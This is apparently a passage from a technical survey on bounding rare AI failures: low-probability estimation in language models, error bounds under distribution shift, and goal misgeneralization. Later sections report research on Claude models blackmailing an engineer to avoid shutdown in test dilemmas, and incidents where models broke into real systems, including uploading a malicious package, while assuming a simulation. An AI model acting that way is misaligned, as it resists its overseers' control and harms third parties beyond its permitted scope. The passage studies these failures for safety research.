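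All these certificates depend on how the tester collects the episodes. *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new noise for each episode, and resets the simulator so that nothing carries over. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) fixes the policy and the solver settings before drawing any test episode. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs of one task as independent. Suppose a policy always fails on 2 per cent of tasks, and a tester runs 100 random tasks 100 times each. The test has a 13 per cent chance of including none of the bad tasks. Treating the 10,000 successful runs as independent would then give a bound of 0.03 per cent on a true failure rate of 2 per cent.

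In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use 200 labelled episodes to certify a bound on the share of unsafe episodes in a training set. They state that the certificate applies to the data, not to the policy trained on it.

An agent that can keep trying poses a further difficulty. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities sometimes split a task into milestones and start the agent several times from each. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From these results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the whole task stayed below 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence.

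If every milestone has the same success probability p, the probability of forty failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>40</sup>. This equals 2.5 per cent when p = 8.8 per cent. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof). If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the record covers only 10 attempts.

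Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance in the prepared test states, whatever has happened before. The evaluation does not test this assumption, which fails if attempts share a hidden cause. For example, suppose an agent keeps its progress and must complete two milestones, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The probability that it completes both in two attempts is 0.01 per cent if the attempts are independent, but 1 per cent if one hidden factor makes all attempts succeed or fail together.

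### Estimating rates too small to sample

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating a failure rate far below 1/n with only n runs of the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in transformer language models with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions in which each token is drawn independently. The rare event was the model giving a chosen token the highest score as the next token. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 2<sup>32</sup> inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities, and chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling was unlikely to find even the most common of these events.

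Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution q that favours failures, and then corrects for the difference:

P(failure) = E<sub>q</sub>[ (P(x)/q(x)) × 1{x fails} ]

Here 1{x fails} is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose q makes every request in A 500,000 times more likely, which gives A a total probability of one half. About 500 of 1,000 draws then land in A, and each counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimate is 500/(1,000 × 500,000), or one in a million. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 draws would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

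Finding a good q is the hard part. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to find tokens at each position that raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more likely. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps of this walk from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. If either method finds no inputs that cause the event, its estimate is zero.

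Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. This does not require finding an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion synthetic vectors.

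Suppose the event requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual in the required way once in 30,000 runs. If the parts are independent, this happens in both at once about once in 900 million runs. The sample probably contains about two examples of each, so four or five of the synthetic vectors have both. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it stopped improving before it became as accurate as importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

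Their mean squared errors in the logarithm of the probability translate into these typical error factors:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve fitted to score differences | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling by token gradients | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

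Even the best method on the largest model was typically wrong by a factor of five. An estimate that accurate can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but unlike the 3/n bound, it has no confidence level. The table also makes the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in deployment. On the same benchmark without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. They instead break the rare event into stages. If one activation vector in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, nine stages reach a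 probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>. At each stage the algorithm discards the vectors below the threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold.

This method had less bias than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method ranked higher depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. When they penalized over- and underestimates equally on a logarithmic scale, the new method did better at all three model sizes. Under Wu and Hilton's main scoring rule, the penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate but only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

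The "true" values are also uncertain. At a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, 4.3 billion samples contain about four occurrences, so the standard error is about 48 per cent of the estimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as empirical estimation rather than certification, partly because some of the activation vectors it explores may not correspond to any text.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to the model's answers instead of its inputs. The method keeps the query fixed and adds a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely. It then samples answers from this altered model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To keep the weights from varying too much, the method can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to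 the original model after the first few tokens.

The experiments covered five open models and 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the queries harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the queries. Importance sampling matched the rates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a rate near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. By the 3/n rule, 500 harmless answers from ordinary sampling would only show that the rate is below 0.6 per cent.

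The comparison left out queries for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it tests the method only down to rates of roughly one in 10,000. The experiments do not check the far lower estimates, such as 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for one query to Phi-4. The rates also depend heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent after another model rephrased the question. A low rate for one wording is therefore only weak evidence that the rate is low for others. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge that makes mistakes.

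*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no samples. It starts from an exact description of the inputs as Gaussian noise and calculates approximate means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations, layer by layer. On random networks 256 neurons wide, its relative error was under 30 per cent for probabilities near two in a million, using only as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples would need. But the networks were untrained, and extending the method to trained or adversarially chosen networks is an open problem.

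### Training a model to lower the estimate

If an estimate of the failure probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can also use it as a training objective and lower it by gradient descent. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalizes adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Lowering an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate is a weighted count of the failing inputs that a search has found, and lowering it trains the model to stop failing on those inputs. Activation extrapolation produces no failing inputs, so lowering its estimate would be a new kind of training.

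The difference matters when failures exist but no feasible search can find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero, whereas treating the hash as random gives the right probability immediately.

The argument explains convincingly how the two kinds of training are related, but there is little evidence that the new kind works. Wu and Hilton did not train a model this way, and their extrapolation method was less accurate than importance sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by lowering a sample-free estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their accuracy guarantees cover random networks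 and not partly trained ones. Any such method faces this problem, because training changes the network and can make the estimate less accurate.

Wu and Hilton define the problem for a formally specified input distribution, but the methods need different amounts of information about that distribution. Importance sampling needs the probability of each input, because it weights each input by P(x)/q(x). The layer-by-layer calculation needs a formula for the whole distribution. Quadratic logit decomposition needs only samples, so a developer could apply it to a log of real requests. Wu and Hilton's distributions are very different from real requests. For example, one consists of random capital letters and punctuation after the words "He screamed" or "She screamed".

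They suggest using a generative model as the input distribution instead, which would provide both samples and their probabilities. The estimate would then apply to requests that the generative model produces, and could badly understate failures on requests that people send often but the generative model rarely produces.

Their more ambitious proposal is to use a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small. They intend this to detect a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is in training. If the total failure probability is below the probability c of an input x, then x cannot be a failure. But c can be extremely small. With the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, a uniformly random string of 20 tokens has a probability of about 10<sup>−94</sup>. Even if the distribution followed real text closely enough to give each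 token a probability of 1 in 20, c would be about 10<sup>−26</sup>. The lowest event probability in their benchmark is only 10<sup>−9</sup>.

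## Average error when the input distribution changes

Chebyshev's inequality and the 3/n rule apply to inputs from P. The office assistant receives inputs from Q, which may differ from P because its users have changed, its developers have added tools, or its own earlier actions affect what it observes next. A small average error under P still limits the average error under Q if P gives enough probability to the inputs that are common under Q.

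### The change-of-measure bound

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x under P and Q, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the density ratio. If p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is, an average under Q equals a weighted average under P:

E<sub>Q</sub>[|e(x)|] = Σ q(x)|e(x)| = Σ p(x)w(x)|e(x)| = E<sub>P</sub>[w(x)|e(x)|]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

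E<sub>Q</sub>[|e(x)|] ≤ ‖w‖<sub>L2(P)</sub> × ‖e‖<sub>L2(P)</sub>

The mean error under Q is at most the root-mean-square error under P times the L2(P) norm of the density ratio. The same argument works for continuous inputs, with integrals in place of sums.

Suppose no request is more than 100 times likelier under Q than under P. The mean of w under P is 1 because the probabilities under Q add up to 1. Since w never exceeds 100, the mean of w² under P is at most 100, so the norm of w is at most 10. If the assistant's average error under P is 0.001, its mean error under Q is at most 0.01. Chebyshev's inequality limits its rate of wrong decisions under P to four per million, and the limit under Q is 100 times higher, at 400 per million.

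If the density ratio can reach one million, the norm can be as large as 1,000 and the bound on the mean error is 1. That bound is useless, since the assistant's scores lie between 0 and 1 and the error can never exceed 1 anyway. No smaller bound is possible, because a Q that draws every request from the one-in-a-million set A has this density ratio, and the assistant errs on every request in A.

The norm of w can be much smaller than its maximum. If Q gives A a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise resembles P, the density ratio w is 10,000 on A and just under 1 elsewhere. Its mean square is then about 0.000001 × 10,000² + 0.98 = 101, so its norm is about 10. The bound on the mean error is about 0.01, which is almost exactly the true value. The maximum matters for the root-mean-square error, because E<sub>Q</sub>[e²] = E<sub>P</sub>[we²] is at most the maximum of w times E<sub>P</sub>[e²].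 Here that bound is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1.

For a given error function e, the bound is exact when Q draws each input with probability proportional to p(x)|e(x)|, which weights the input's original probability by the size of the policy's error on it. Someone who probes the assistant and returns to the inputs that make it fail produces roughly this kind of distribution.

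Density ratios for text can become very large because the probability of a request is a product over its tokens. If each of 20 tokens is twice as likely under Q as under P, given the tokens before it, the whole request is 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times as likely. A modest change in how people write can therefore make the bound useless, even if the assistant handles the new requests well.

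The bound does not limit the error on inputs that have zero probability under P. Suppose the developers connect the assistant to a payment system after training, and no training request involved a payment. The average error under P is then the same whatever the assistant does with payments. If 5 per cent of requests under Q are for payments, they can add up to 0.05 to the average error under Q, even if the average error under P is zero.

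### Norms as sets of distributions

A guarantee in a given norm amounts to a promise about a set of deployment distributions. If the developers can tolerate a mean error of 0.05 and have shown that the L2(P) error is at most 0.001, the guarantee covers every Q whose density ratio has an L2(P) norm of at most 50. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives similar bounds for other norms:

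| Error known to be at most ε | Bound on the mean error under Q | Distributions with a finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| L<sup>1</sup>(P) | ε × the largest density ratio | those with a bounded density ratio |
| L<sup>2</sup>(P) | ε × the L2(P) norm of the density ratio | those whose density ratio has a finite mean square |
| Essential supremum under P | ε | all that give zero probability wherever P does |
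| Uniform over K | ε | all distributions on K |

If P lies on K, the set of distributions in each row includes the set in the row above. The uniform error exactly equals the largest mean error under any distribution on K, because Q can put all its probability on inputs where the error is arbitrarily close to its maximum. A developer who wants protection against every possible Q on K therefore needs a uniform bound, but one who can rule out extreme density ratios can use a weaker bound.

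Approximation theorems exist for such intermediate sets too. Hornik's theorem for average error provides a network suited to one P, while the uniform theorems provide one network for every distribution on a compact set but need a continuous target. In October 2025, Ceylan and Prömel (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Approximation Property of Neural Networks*, proved a result between the two. For a suitable family M of distributions, any bounded measurable target f\* and any ε > 0, there is a single network f̂ with

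E<sub>Q</sub>[|f̂(x) − f\*(x)|] < ε for every Q in M

The family must be weakly compact, which implies that all its members have densities relative to one finite reference measure and that these densities are uniformly integrable. Uniform integrability means that for every tolerance, there is a single threshold such that each member has at most that much probability where its density exceeds the threshold. A common upper bound on the densities ensures uniform integrability.

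The refusal rule used as an example for the universal approximation theorems also shows what the condition excludes. The ideal assistant carries out requests whose danger x is below 0.5 and declines the rest. Let M contain every distribution that spreads requests evenly over a strip of danger levels at least 0.01 wide. Each has a density at most 100 times that of an even spread from 0 to 1. A score that falls from 1 to 0 along a ramp 0.00004 wide, centred on 0.5, has a mean error of 0.00001 over the whole interval and at most 0.001 under any distribution in M. The uniform error is still 0.5, reached at x = 0.5, but M excludes distributions concentrated in a narrower strip around that point.

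If M also contains arbitrarily narrow strips, no continuous network can have a small mean error on all of them. On a very narrow strip centred on 0.5, the score is close to some value v throughout, while the target is 1 on half the strip and 0 on the other half. The mean error is close to (|1 − v| + |v|)/2, which is at least 1/2. Each narrow strip has a bounded density, but no single threshold works for all of them.

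Ceylan and Prömel's proof generalizes the change-of-measure bound. Because the densities in M are uniformly integrable, there is a convex function, growing faster than linearly, that defines a norm bounded over all of them. Ceylan and Prömel measure the network's error in a matching norm. The mean error under any Q in M is at most twice the product of the two norms, so it is enough to find a network with small error in the matching norm. When the convex function is the square, both norms are L<sup>2</sup> norms and the argument is essentially Cauchy–Schwarz.

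The theorem holds for ReLU networks on the whole input space, with a width of one more than the number of inputs and outputs combined. It only proves that a network exists, and doesn't show how to find it from training data. The network also depends on M, so someone has to specify the possible deployment distributions first.

### How least squares can multiply a small error

When the target belongs to the class of functions being searched, more data from P will usually correct for a moderate shift, because the average error under P falls towards zero and a fixed density ratio only multiplies it by a fixed factor. The shift is harder to correct for when the class contains only an approximation to the target.

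In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) studied a learner that sees n labelled examples from P and knows nothing about Q. The target is the same under both distributions, and the density ratio is at most C. The class F is finite and contains a function g whose uniform error is at most ε, so g's mean squared error is at most ε² under any Q. They asked whether the learner can find a function about as good.

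Ordinary least squares picks the function with the smallest mean squared error on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its mean squared error under Q is at most a constant times

Cε² + C log(|F|/δ)/n

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. The proof first bounds the mean squared error under P by 3ε² plus a term that shrinks as n grows. It then multiplies everything by C, using the change-of-measure argument. The second part of the bound vanishes with enough data, although the shift makes each example worth only 1/C as much. The first part remains even with unlimited data.

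An example with two functions shows that the loss is real. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is 1/2 everywhere. With ε = 0.01 and C = 100, the class contains:

- a good function, equal to 0.51 everywhere;
- a bad function, equal to 0.599 for inputs up to 0.01 and exactly 0.5 for the rest.

The good function has a mean squared error of 0.0001 under P. The bad one has 0.01 × 0.099² = 0.000098, so least squares with unlimited data chooses it. If deployment inputs all fall between 0 and 0.01, the bad function's mean squared error rises to 0.0098, while the good function's stays at 0.0001. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. It occurs because least squares compares average squared error under P, and the bad function's slightly smaller error on 99 per cent of inputs outweighs its large error on the other 1 per cent.

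Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, removes that trade. It compares each pair of functions only on the inputs where they differ by at least some threshold τ, and chooses the function whose worst comparison is best:

minimize over f in F: max<sub>g′ in F</sub> (1/n) Σ 1{|f(x<sub>i</sub>) − g′(x<sub>i</sub>)| ≥ τ} × [(f(x<sub>i</sub>) − y<sub>i</sub>)² − (g′(x<sub>i</sub>) − y<sub>i</sub>)²]

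Here y<sub>i</sub> is the label of the i-th example. With τ = 3ε = 0.03, the two functions in the example differ enough to be compared only on inputs up to 0.01, where the gap is 0.089. The good function is closer to the target there, so it wins the comparison. The bad function's slightly smaller errors on other inputs are no longer included.

The same reasoning works for any f in the class. Where f differs from g by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε from the target and g is at most ε from it, so g is better at every such input. Where they differ by less than 3ε, f is within 4ε of the target. The algorithm ignores those inputs, but an error of 4ε is tolerable wherever Q puts its probability. The final bound on the mean squared error under Q is

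17ε² + a constant × C log(|F|/δ)/n

With unlimited data, the root-mean-square error is at most about 4.1ε, however large C is. With least squares, it can be nearly 10ε when C = 100 and nearly 50ε when C = 2,500. When C is below 17, the new guarantee is no better than the worst case for least squares.

This result depends on the norm used to measure how close the class is to the target. If the class is close only in L2(P), the bad function might be its only member, and any learner restricted to the class would then have the amplified error. If the class is uniformly close, it contains a function whose error stays small when the input distribution changes.

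Two more obvious remedies fall short. Minimizing the largest error on the sample can fail when the labels are noisy, even if the good function is uniformly close to the correct predictions. If a label is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 1/4 has a largest error of 3/4, while a prediction of 1/2 has a largest error of only 1/2 and so scores better. A standard method that averages functions from the class reduces but does not remove the amplification in the two-function example. For C = 100, it leaves a mean squared error of about 30ε², compared with nearly 100ε² for least squares.

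Disagreement-based regression is so far a theoretical solution. It doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, and the proof covers only finite classes. Amortila and colleagues leave open how common the amplification is in practice, but their result shows that data from P can be enough to avoid it.

If the developers know Q, or have unlabelled inputs from it, they can weight each training example by its density ratio so that the training loss estimates the error under Q. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that this correction achieves the best possible rate when the ratio is known and has a finite mean square. Developers usually have to estimate the ratio, however, and the correction can then be fragile even under seemingly minor shifts.

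Large weights also make the result depend on a few examples. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) simulates training inputs that follow a bell curve centred on 1 and deployment inputs that follow a narrower one centred on 1.8 or 2.0. The density ratio peaks at about 11 in the first case and 29 in the second. Weighted least squares did poorly under the stronger shift, while ordinary least squares remained competitive when the sample was small and noisy. Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occur in the training data.

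### Goal misgeneralization

Two policies can agree on every training input and still pursue different goals in deployment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it achieves. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

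Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills under the new distribution but uses them for something other than the intended goal. If the agent got stuck or died instead, that would be a capability failure. The difference matters because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach much worse outcomes than one that stops working.

"Get the coin" and "run to the right" require the same behaviour on every training level, because the coin is always at the right end. If one is the target and the agent learns the other, the error under the training distribution P is zero in every L<sup>p</sup> norm, including the essential supremum. Levels with the coin elsewhere have probability zero under P, so these norms do not bound the error on them.

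The experimenters then placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, and goal misgeneralization fell sharply. The density ratio helps explain why such a small share could matter, because if 2 per cent of training levels come from the test distribution, no level can be more than 50 times as likely in testing as in training. A ratio of 50 doesn't guarantee success, but an agent that ignores the coin now loses reward during training.

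An infinite density ratio doesn't guarantee failure either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere, even though levels with the coin on the far left still had probability zero in training. A similar change worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner. Enlarging the area where the cheese could appear improved results, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. In a later study of the coin game, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent kept learning on the test levels without reward information and reportedly learned to go for the coin.

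Sometimes the training data do not determine what the target should be. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training rewards were consistent with both.

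Explicit safety constraints do not remove the problem. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms designed to respect such constraints on simulated diabetes treatment. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained a policy on one patient and tested it on nine others, whose bodies respond differently to insulin and food. For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time with blood glucose in the safe range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, in one case from 87 to 77 per cent. The eighth kept even its training patient in range only 37 per cent of the time, which left little room for a drop.

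Adding a filter that predicts each patient's glucose and discourages dangerous actions recovered up to 14 points. A theorem shows that if the predictor overestimates glucose by at most a set margin with probability 1 − α, any action the filter permits keeps glucose above the lower limit with at least that probability. The predictor adapts to recent readings from the new patient, which makes the assumption more plausible. But data from the training patient cannot establish the assumption, because it concerns the predictor's accuracy on the new patient.

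### Training on the test, and training on something else

The possible goals of a language model can't be neatly listed, so evidence about its behaviour under new conditions comes from comparing different tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct one kind of misbehaviour in its Claude models. The models faced fictional dilemmas in which, for example, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time of Claude 4, most of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in these tests the model used software tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think this difference largely explains the misbehaviour.

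They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on new dilemmas of the same kind as those in the tests. About 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving properly reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as many of these reduced it to about 1 per cent. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

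They then tried a quite different kind of training example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on the audits. The quality of the answers was essential. A model rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

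Other indirect training also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The change-of-measure bound is consistent with both findings but predicts neither. Training on test-like dilemmas reduces error on that distribution, but results on an audit that rarely presents such dilemmas may or may not improve. Advice conversations hardly overlap with the test, so any bound based on them would be useless, yet training on them transferred to the test. Transfer depends on how the model generalizes, which the density ratio does not measure. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that explaining the reasons for good behaviour teaches more than examples of the behaviour alone, but they acknowledge that they do not fully understand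 why several of their methods work.

The first finding is the more practical one for developers. Training on data that resembles a test can lower the failure rate on that test without lowering it elsewhere, so the test becomes much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models differ in other ways. The audits also cover a limited set of situations, so good results on them do not rule out failures in others.

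### When a model expects a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

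In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that assumed "this is not real" during training was often correct. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. The problem closely resembles the one in CoinRun. If the training data contain few real consequences, a policy that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real can be hard to tell apart from one that is careful everywhere. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or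 destructive actions on the grounds that the environment was simulated.

But a false belief caused by unfamiliar conditions cannot be the whole explanation. When investigators reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no single cause in training.

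Tests before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

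The results are also hard to apply to real systems because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these exercises. The results don't show what the same models would do if they treated the damage as real. More realistic exercises should help, but a model may detect differences that people miss. If it can distinguish every test from real use, the test and deployment distributions don't overlap, and no number of tests without a failure can bound the failure rate in deployment.

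## Whether uniform accuracy can be learned from samples

For any continuous target on a compact set, some network has small uniform error, but a developer still has to find that network from examples. The number of examples needed depends on what the developer already knows about the target.

### Bumps between the samples

Suppose the inputs are points in the d-dimensional unit cube, and the developer knows only that the target is 1-Lipschitz in the max metric, meaning that its values at two inputs differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding coordinates. Cutting each side of the cube into five equal parts gives 5<sup>d</sup> cells of side 0.2. One exact sample at the centre of each cell is enough for a uniform error of 0.1, because every input lies within 0.1 of the nearest centre and the learner can copy the value there.

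No learner can guarantee an error below 0.1 with fewer than 5<sup>d</sup> samples, because at least one of the 5<sup>d</sup> cells then has no sample inside it. One possible target rises from 0 at the edge of that cell to 0.1 at its centre and is 0 everywhere else. Another is the negative of that function. Both are 1-Lipschitz and equal 0 at every sample, so the learner receives the same data from either target and returns the same function. At the centre of the cell, that function differs from at least one of the targets by at least 0.1. The number 5<sup>d</sup> is about 30 billion for 15 coordinates and about 8 × 10<sup>69</sup> for 100.

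A developer might hope to need far fewer samples after learning that the target is itself a small neural network. Berner and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks this hope is mistaken. Suppose the target can be any ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers of width up to 3d, and weights no larger than c in absolute value. An algorithm that reaches uniform error ε for every such target needs at least

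m ≥ ( c<sup>ℓ</sup> (3d)<sup>ℓ−2</sup> / (512ε) )<sup>d</sup>

samples. With d = 15, c = 2, ℓ = 7 and ε = 1/1024, this is about 10<sup>160</sup>, while the universe contains perhaps 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The network itself has only about 11,000 parameters (weights and biases).

The proof again places a bump between the samples, this time one that a small network can represent. Three ReLU neurons can form a tent in one coordinate, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0, so 3d neurons can form a tent in every coordinate. A neuron in the next layer computes max(0, t<sub>1</sub> + … + t<sub>d</sub> − (d − 1)), where t<sub>i</sub> is the height of the i-th tent. This is positive only inside the small cube where all the tents are positive. The remaining layers amplify the bump, each by a factor of up to about 3dc, which is why the bound grows so quickly with depth. A bump that fits between 10<sup>160</sup>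 evenly spaced points in 15 dimensions is about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> wide, but it can still reach a height of 1/1024.

Choosing each point after seeing the earlier answers doesn't help, because as long as every answer is 0, the answers don't show which unsampled cell contains the bump. Choosing points at random doesn't help either. If there are twice as many cells as samples, at least half the cells contain no sample, so the samples miss a bump in a randomly chosen cell at least half the time.

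Berner and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the number of samples needed. Limits on the weights also limit the network's slope, so it is enough to sample a fine enough grid and give every other input the value at its nearest grid point. In the example this takes about 10<sup>243</sup> samples. The upper and lower bounds are far apart, but both grow as ε<sup>−d</sup>.

### The theory-to-practice gap

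The same bump hardly affects the average error. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, a bump of height h that fills one of m equal cells adds at most h/√m to the L<sup>2</sup> error. Standard learning theory shows that a small average error can be achieved from samples. For a class of bounded functions, reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes on the order of D/ε<sup>4</sup> samples, where D is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how varied the class is. For ReLU networks, D grows only polynomially with the number of weights and layers. This bound does not cover computing time, which may still be prohibitive because the learner has to find the best fit.

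Adcock and Dexter found in experiments that trained networks fall well short of the accuracy that approximation theorems show is possible, and called this difference the theory-to-practice gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, proved that the gap is unavoidable when learning from point samples. Suppose the inputs have ten coordinates and the developer knows that networks with n weights can approximate the target with a uniform error of 1/n. A network with 100 weights can then achieve an error of 0.01, but an algorithm needs at least on the order of 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, samples to find such an approximation for every target of this kind. If the approximating networks may be arbitrarily deep, the guaranteed uniform error does not fall as any power of the number of samples.

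Polynomials have no such gap. If polynomials with N coefficients approximate a class of smooth functions at a certain rate, about N samples are enough to achieve that rate. The obstacle is therefore particular to neural networks, which can represent a narrow bump with few weights.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extended the result to every L<sup>p</sup> norm. If the guaranteed error falls as m<sup>−β</sup> with m samples, β can be at most about 1/p + 1/d. The bump explains both terms, since its height shrinks as m<sup>−1/d</sup> and its small volume contributes a further factor of m<sup>−1/p</sup>. With 100 coordinates, and ignoring constant factors, the limits are:

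| Error measure | Largest possible β | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L<sup>2</sup> | 0.51 | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| L<sup>4</sup> | 0.26 | 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| L<sup>10</sup> | 0.11 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 10<sup>200</sup> |

Raising p made Chebyshev's inequality much tighter, but the table shows that a developer who wants a strong bound on rare failures from a high L<sup>p</sup> norm needs many more samples to establish it.

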